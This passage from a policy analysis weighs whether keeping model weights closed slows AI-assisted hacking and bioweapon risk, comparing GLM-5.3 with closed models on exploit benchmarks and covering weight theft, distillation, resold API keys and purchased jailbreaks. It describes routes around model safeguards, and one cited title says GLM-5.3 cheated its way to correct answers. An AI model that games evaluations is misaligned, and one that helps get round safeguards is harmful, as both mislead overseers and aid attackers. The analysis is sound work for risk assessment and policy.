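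In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk tabulates, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. ExploitBench uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A second test asked the models to take full control of other open-source programs. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. An attacker limited to open models therefore went from no success on this test to some success in a single release, which a gap measured in months doesn't show.

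Vonk also describes a less formal trial in which a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 largely repeated it, at least at building exploits. On ExploitBench, which scores models by how many steps they achieve towards a full exploit, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai announced a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2's release. CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently, but that would not fully explain such a large improvement.

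By August, however, Anthropic's partners had Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's own comparison. In a timed test, Mythos 5 completed 181 attack-development tasks in two hours and 247 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130 in the same times. These defenders had lost exclusive use of the April capability but still had a stronger model.

GLM-5.3 seems to trail further in long attacks than in short ones. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

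Irregular also found that memory can affect some of these scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so memory can shrink or widen the measured gap, depending on which model has seen more of the code.

The gap varies even more between subjects, so "four months behind" is an average that depends on which subjects the tests covered. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 was about as good as the best closed models at recognising that several social media accounts belonged to the same person, except in the hardest cases. But the software it wrote to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle succeeded in 1.6% of launches, against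 20% for Claude Opus 5's.

The gap may also matter less to attackers than these comparisons suggest. CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, and only a small group has access to Mythos. The best open model may already be the best one available to someone whose requests the closed services block, even if it is half a year behind.

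### Theft, copying and resold access

Withholding can also fail before a competitor catches up. Someone may steal the weights, train another model on the closed model's answers, or buy access from a person who has it. These three routes affect the safeguards quite differently.

| How the capability gets out | What the attacker has | Safeguards still in place | What the original developer can do |
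|---|---|---|---|
| Another company publishes an equally capable model | That company's weights | Only those in the weights, which the attacker can remove | Nothing |
| Theft of the weights | The original model | Only those in the weights, which the thief can remove | Nothing about the stolen copy |
| Training on the model's answers | A new model, possibly weaker | Whatever its maker chooses to add | Close the accounts that collect answers |
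| Stolen or resold access | An account or a key | Nearly all of them | Close the account or cancel the key |

Theft would do the most damage because the thief gets the full capability at once, but it wouldn't necessarily spread the capability further. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself and would have the hardware to run it, while a criminal might publish it or sell copies. Evidence on theft is thin, partly because careful thefts go undetected. The best-known escape of a restricted model was a leak in early 2023. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. The leak shows the danger of giving weights to outsiders, however carefully chosen, but not how well a company can protect weights that never leave its servers.

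Training a new model on another model's answers is called distillation. The copier sends the original model a large number of questions and uses its answers as training examples. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the copier doesn't need them. Controlling access does help, because the questions have to go through accounts that the developer can watch and close.

The evidence for distillation consists mostly of accusations. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House also accused foreign companies of distilling American models, but said the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable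 only on certain benchmarks.

Lebovic (2026) disputes that last point in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested whether models could rediscover and exploit ten real flaws that his team had found, including one at a major American bank. Because the flaws were not public, no developer could have trained a model to pass. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6 and released only two months after it, did better than Opus 4.6. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and CAISI and AISI both found that the newer GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.6. Still, the result suggests that a distilled model can surpass the model it was distilled from.

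Restricting a model to a few partners should make it much harder to distil than one sold to the public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview within five months. Z.ai attributed the model's hacking skill to practice in controlled environments, which requires no access to anyone else's model. Distillation may have helped with the general abilities underlying that skill, but stopping it completely would probably not have delayed GLM-5.3 for long.

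Hackers also buy ready-made jailbreaks and stolen API keys, which let them send requests at someone else's expense, a threat analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios. The developer can still screen these requests with classifiers and log them, because they go to its servers, but it doesn't know who is really sending them. This matters most when a company relaxes its safeguards for certain customers, because a key stolen from a vetted security team could give an attacker the capability that the company was withholding. A key stolen from an ordinary account gives access only to the same guarded model that everyone else uses.

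Resale is therefore a failure of access control that a developer can repair. Any harm it enables should be counted as harm from closed models, since the attacker uses one. The analyst thought GLM-5.2 would let hackers avoid buying resold access, because they could download it and build their own tools.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which it announced on the same day as the model. Accounts from some partners, collected by Epoch AI, add detail to the total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trying to break into one's own systems) in under three weeks. Palo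 Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first.

Companies with privileged access to a product have some reason to praise it. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw 30 days after the announcement and the software's maintainers published a fix on day 75. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around day 143, so users would have had about 68 days to update. Browsers mostly update themselves within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need a year.

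People who don't install a patch can end up worse off once it is published, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model works out an attack. An attacker can do the same with any published fix to open-source software, and a model like GLM-5.3 shortens the work of exploiting the flaw on machines that still have it. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the following months for much the same reason.

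People disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both seem right, but about different defenders. A Linux patch protects a very large number of systems, including many at organisations that never had access to Mythos, but only once somebody installs it.

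Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That is a strong argument against relying on withholding forever. But preparation takes time, and withholding a model for a few months provides some of that time, though it is wasted if companies treat the closed model as the defence and put off the repairs.

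### A head start in biology

A company can copy a software fix to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and injected. If Amodei is right that defending against an engineered virus would take years, a lead of four to seven months covers only a small part of that time.

The lead may also be shorter in biology, or may hardly exist for some kinds of knowledge. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on a set of graduate-level science questions (91.4% and 92.9%). On a harder science test, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. Both gaps are much smaller than the one on ExploitBench. However, exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology don't show whether a model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work, and several models score near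 the maximum on the easier test.

A delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that free access to a capability would lead to one serious attack every ten years on average. Keeping it out of reach for another six months would then avoid 0.05 attacks on average, which is worth a lot if an attack could kill millions of people. But the delay postpones the risk only once, whereas each round of early access in software can leave defenders a little safer.

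Preparation in biology would have to build up in a similar way. Stocks of protective equipment and better screening of DNA orders would still help after an open model caught up. Developers could also use the time to improve the training-data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so that the next capable open model is trained on less information about dangerous viruses. Keeping weights private doesn't make any of this happen automatically, and most of it is work for governments and other companies.

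### Whether harm followed

If open weights are as dangerous as some defenders of withholding fear, the release of GLM-5.3 should eventually cause visible harm. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 6, 2026), Nathan Lambert pointed out that little serious harm was visible more than a month after the release. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

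It does weaken predictions of immediate disaster. Earlier evidence also suggested that having a capable model is not enough. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Yet Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-made malware and many of the exploits researchers had seen in real use weren't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

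How much the silence proves depends on how likely the public was to find out. Let *p* be the probability one would have given, before looking, that GLM-5.3 had already helped with a serious attack. Let *s* be the chance that such an attack would by then have been publicly tied to the model. After hearing of no such case, the probability should fall to

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If *p* starts at 50%, it falls to 17% when *s* is 80%, but only to 47% when *s* is 10%. The lower value of *s* seems closer to the truth, because victims discover a break-in, often weeks or months later, but usually can't tell which model the attacker used. If the attacker ran a private copy, no company has logs that could identify the model.

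The public record is also skewed towards closed models. Saxe refers to two well-documented cases, one of them an espionage campaign, in which hackers used AI agents through much of an attack. Both cases come from Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic could describe them because the attackers used its service. The same attack run on downloaded weights would probably be reported as an ordinary break-in.

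A rise in AI-assisted attacks after August wouldn't settle the question either. Some attackers might be using stolen or resold access to closed models, which keeping the weights private doesn't prevent. A rise could also come from better automated tools, which make every model more useful to an attacker, or from defenders looking harder for signs of AI. If the attacks were of familiar kinds, attackers may have had little need for the advanced exploit-building that set GLM-5.3 apart from earlier open models. Low cost might matter more to them, and if so, withholding only the most capable models would prevent few of these attacks.

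Even a full count of the attacks carried out with GLM-5.3 would not show how many its release caused, because some of the attackers would have used GLM-5.2, jailbroken a closed model or bought a stolen key if Z.ai had kept the weights. Investigators could get closer to an answer by recording which model an attacker used whenever they seize a server or recover an attacker's tools. They could then check whether attacks that GLM-5.3 can carry out but GLM-5.2 cannot became more common after August, compared with attacks that both models can carry out. If only the first kind increased, the new weights would be a likely cause. If both kinds increased equally, better tools or cheaper access would be a more plausible explanation.
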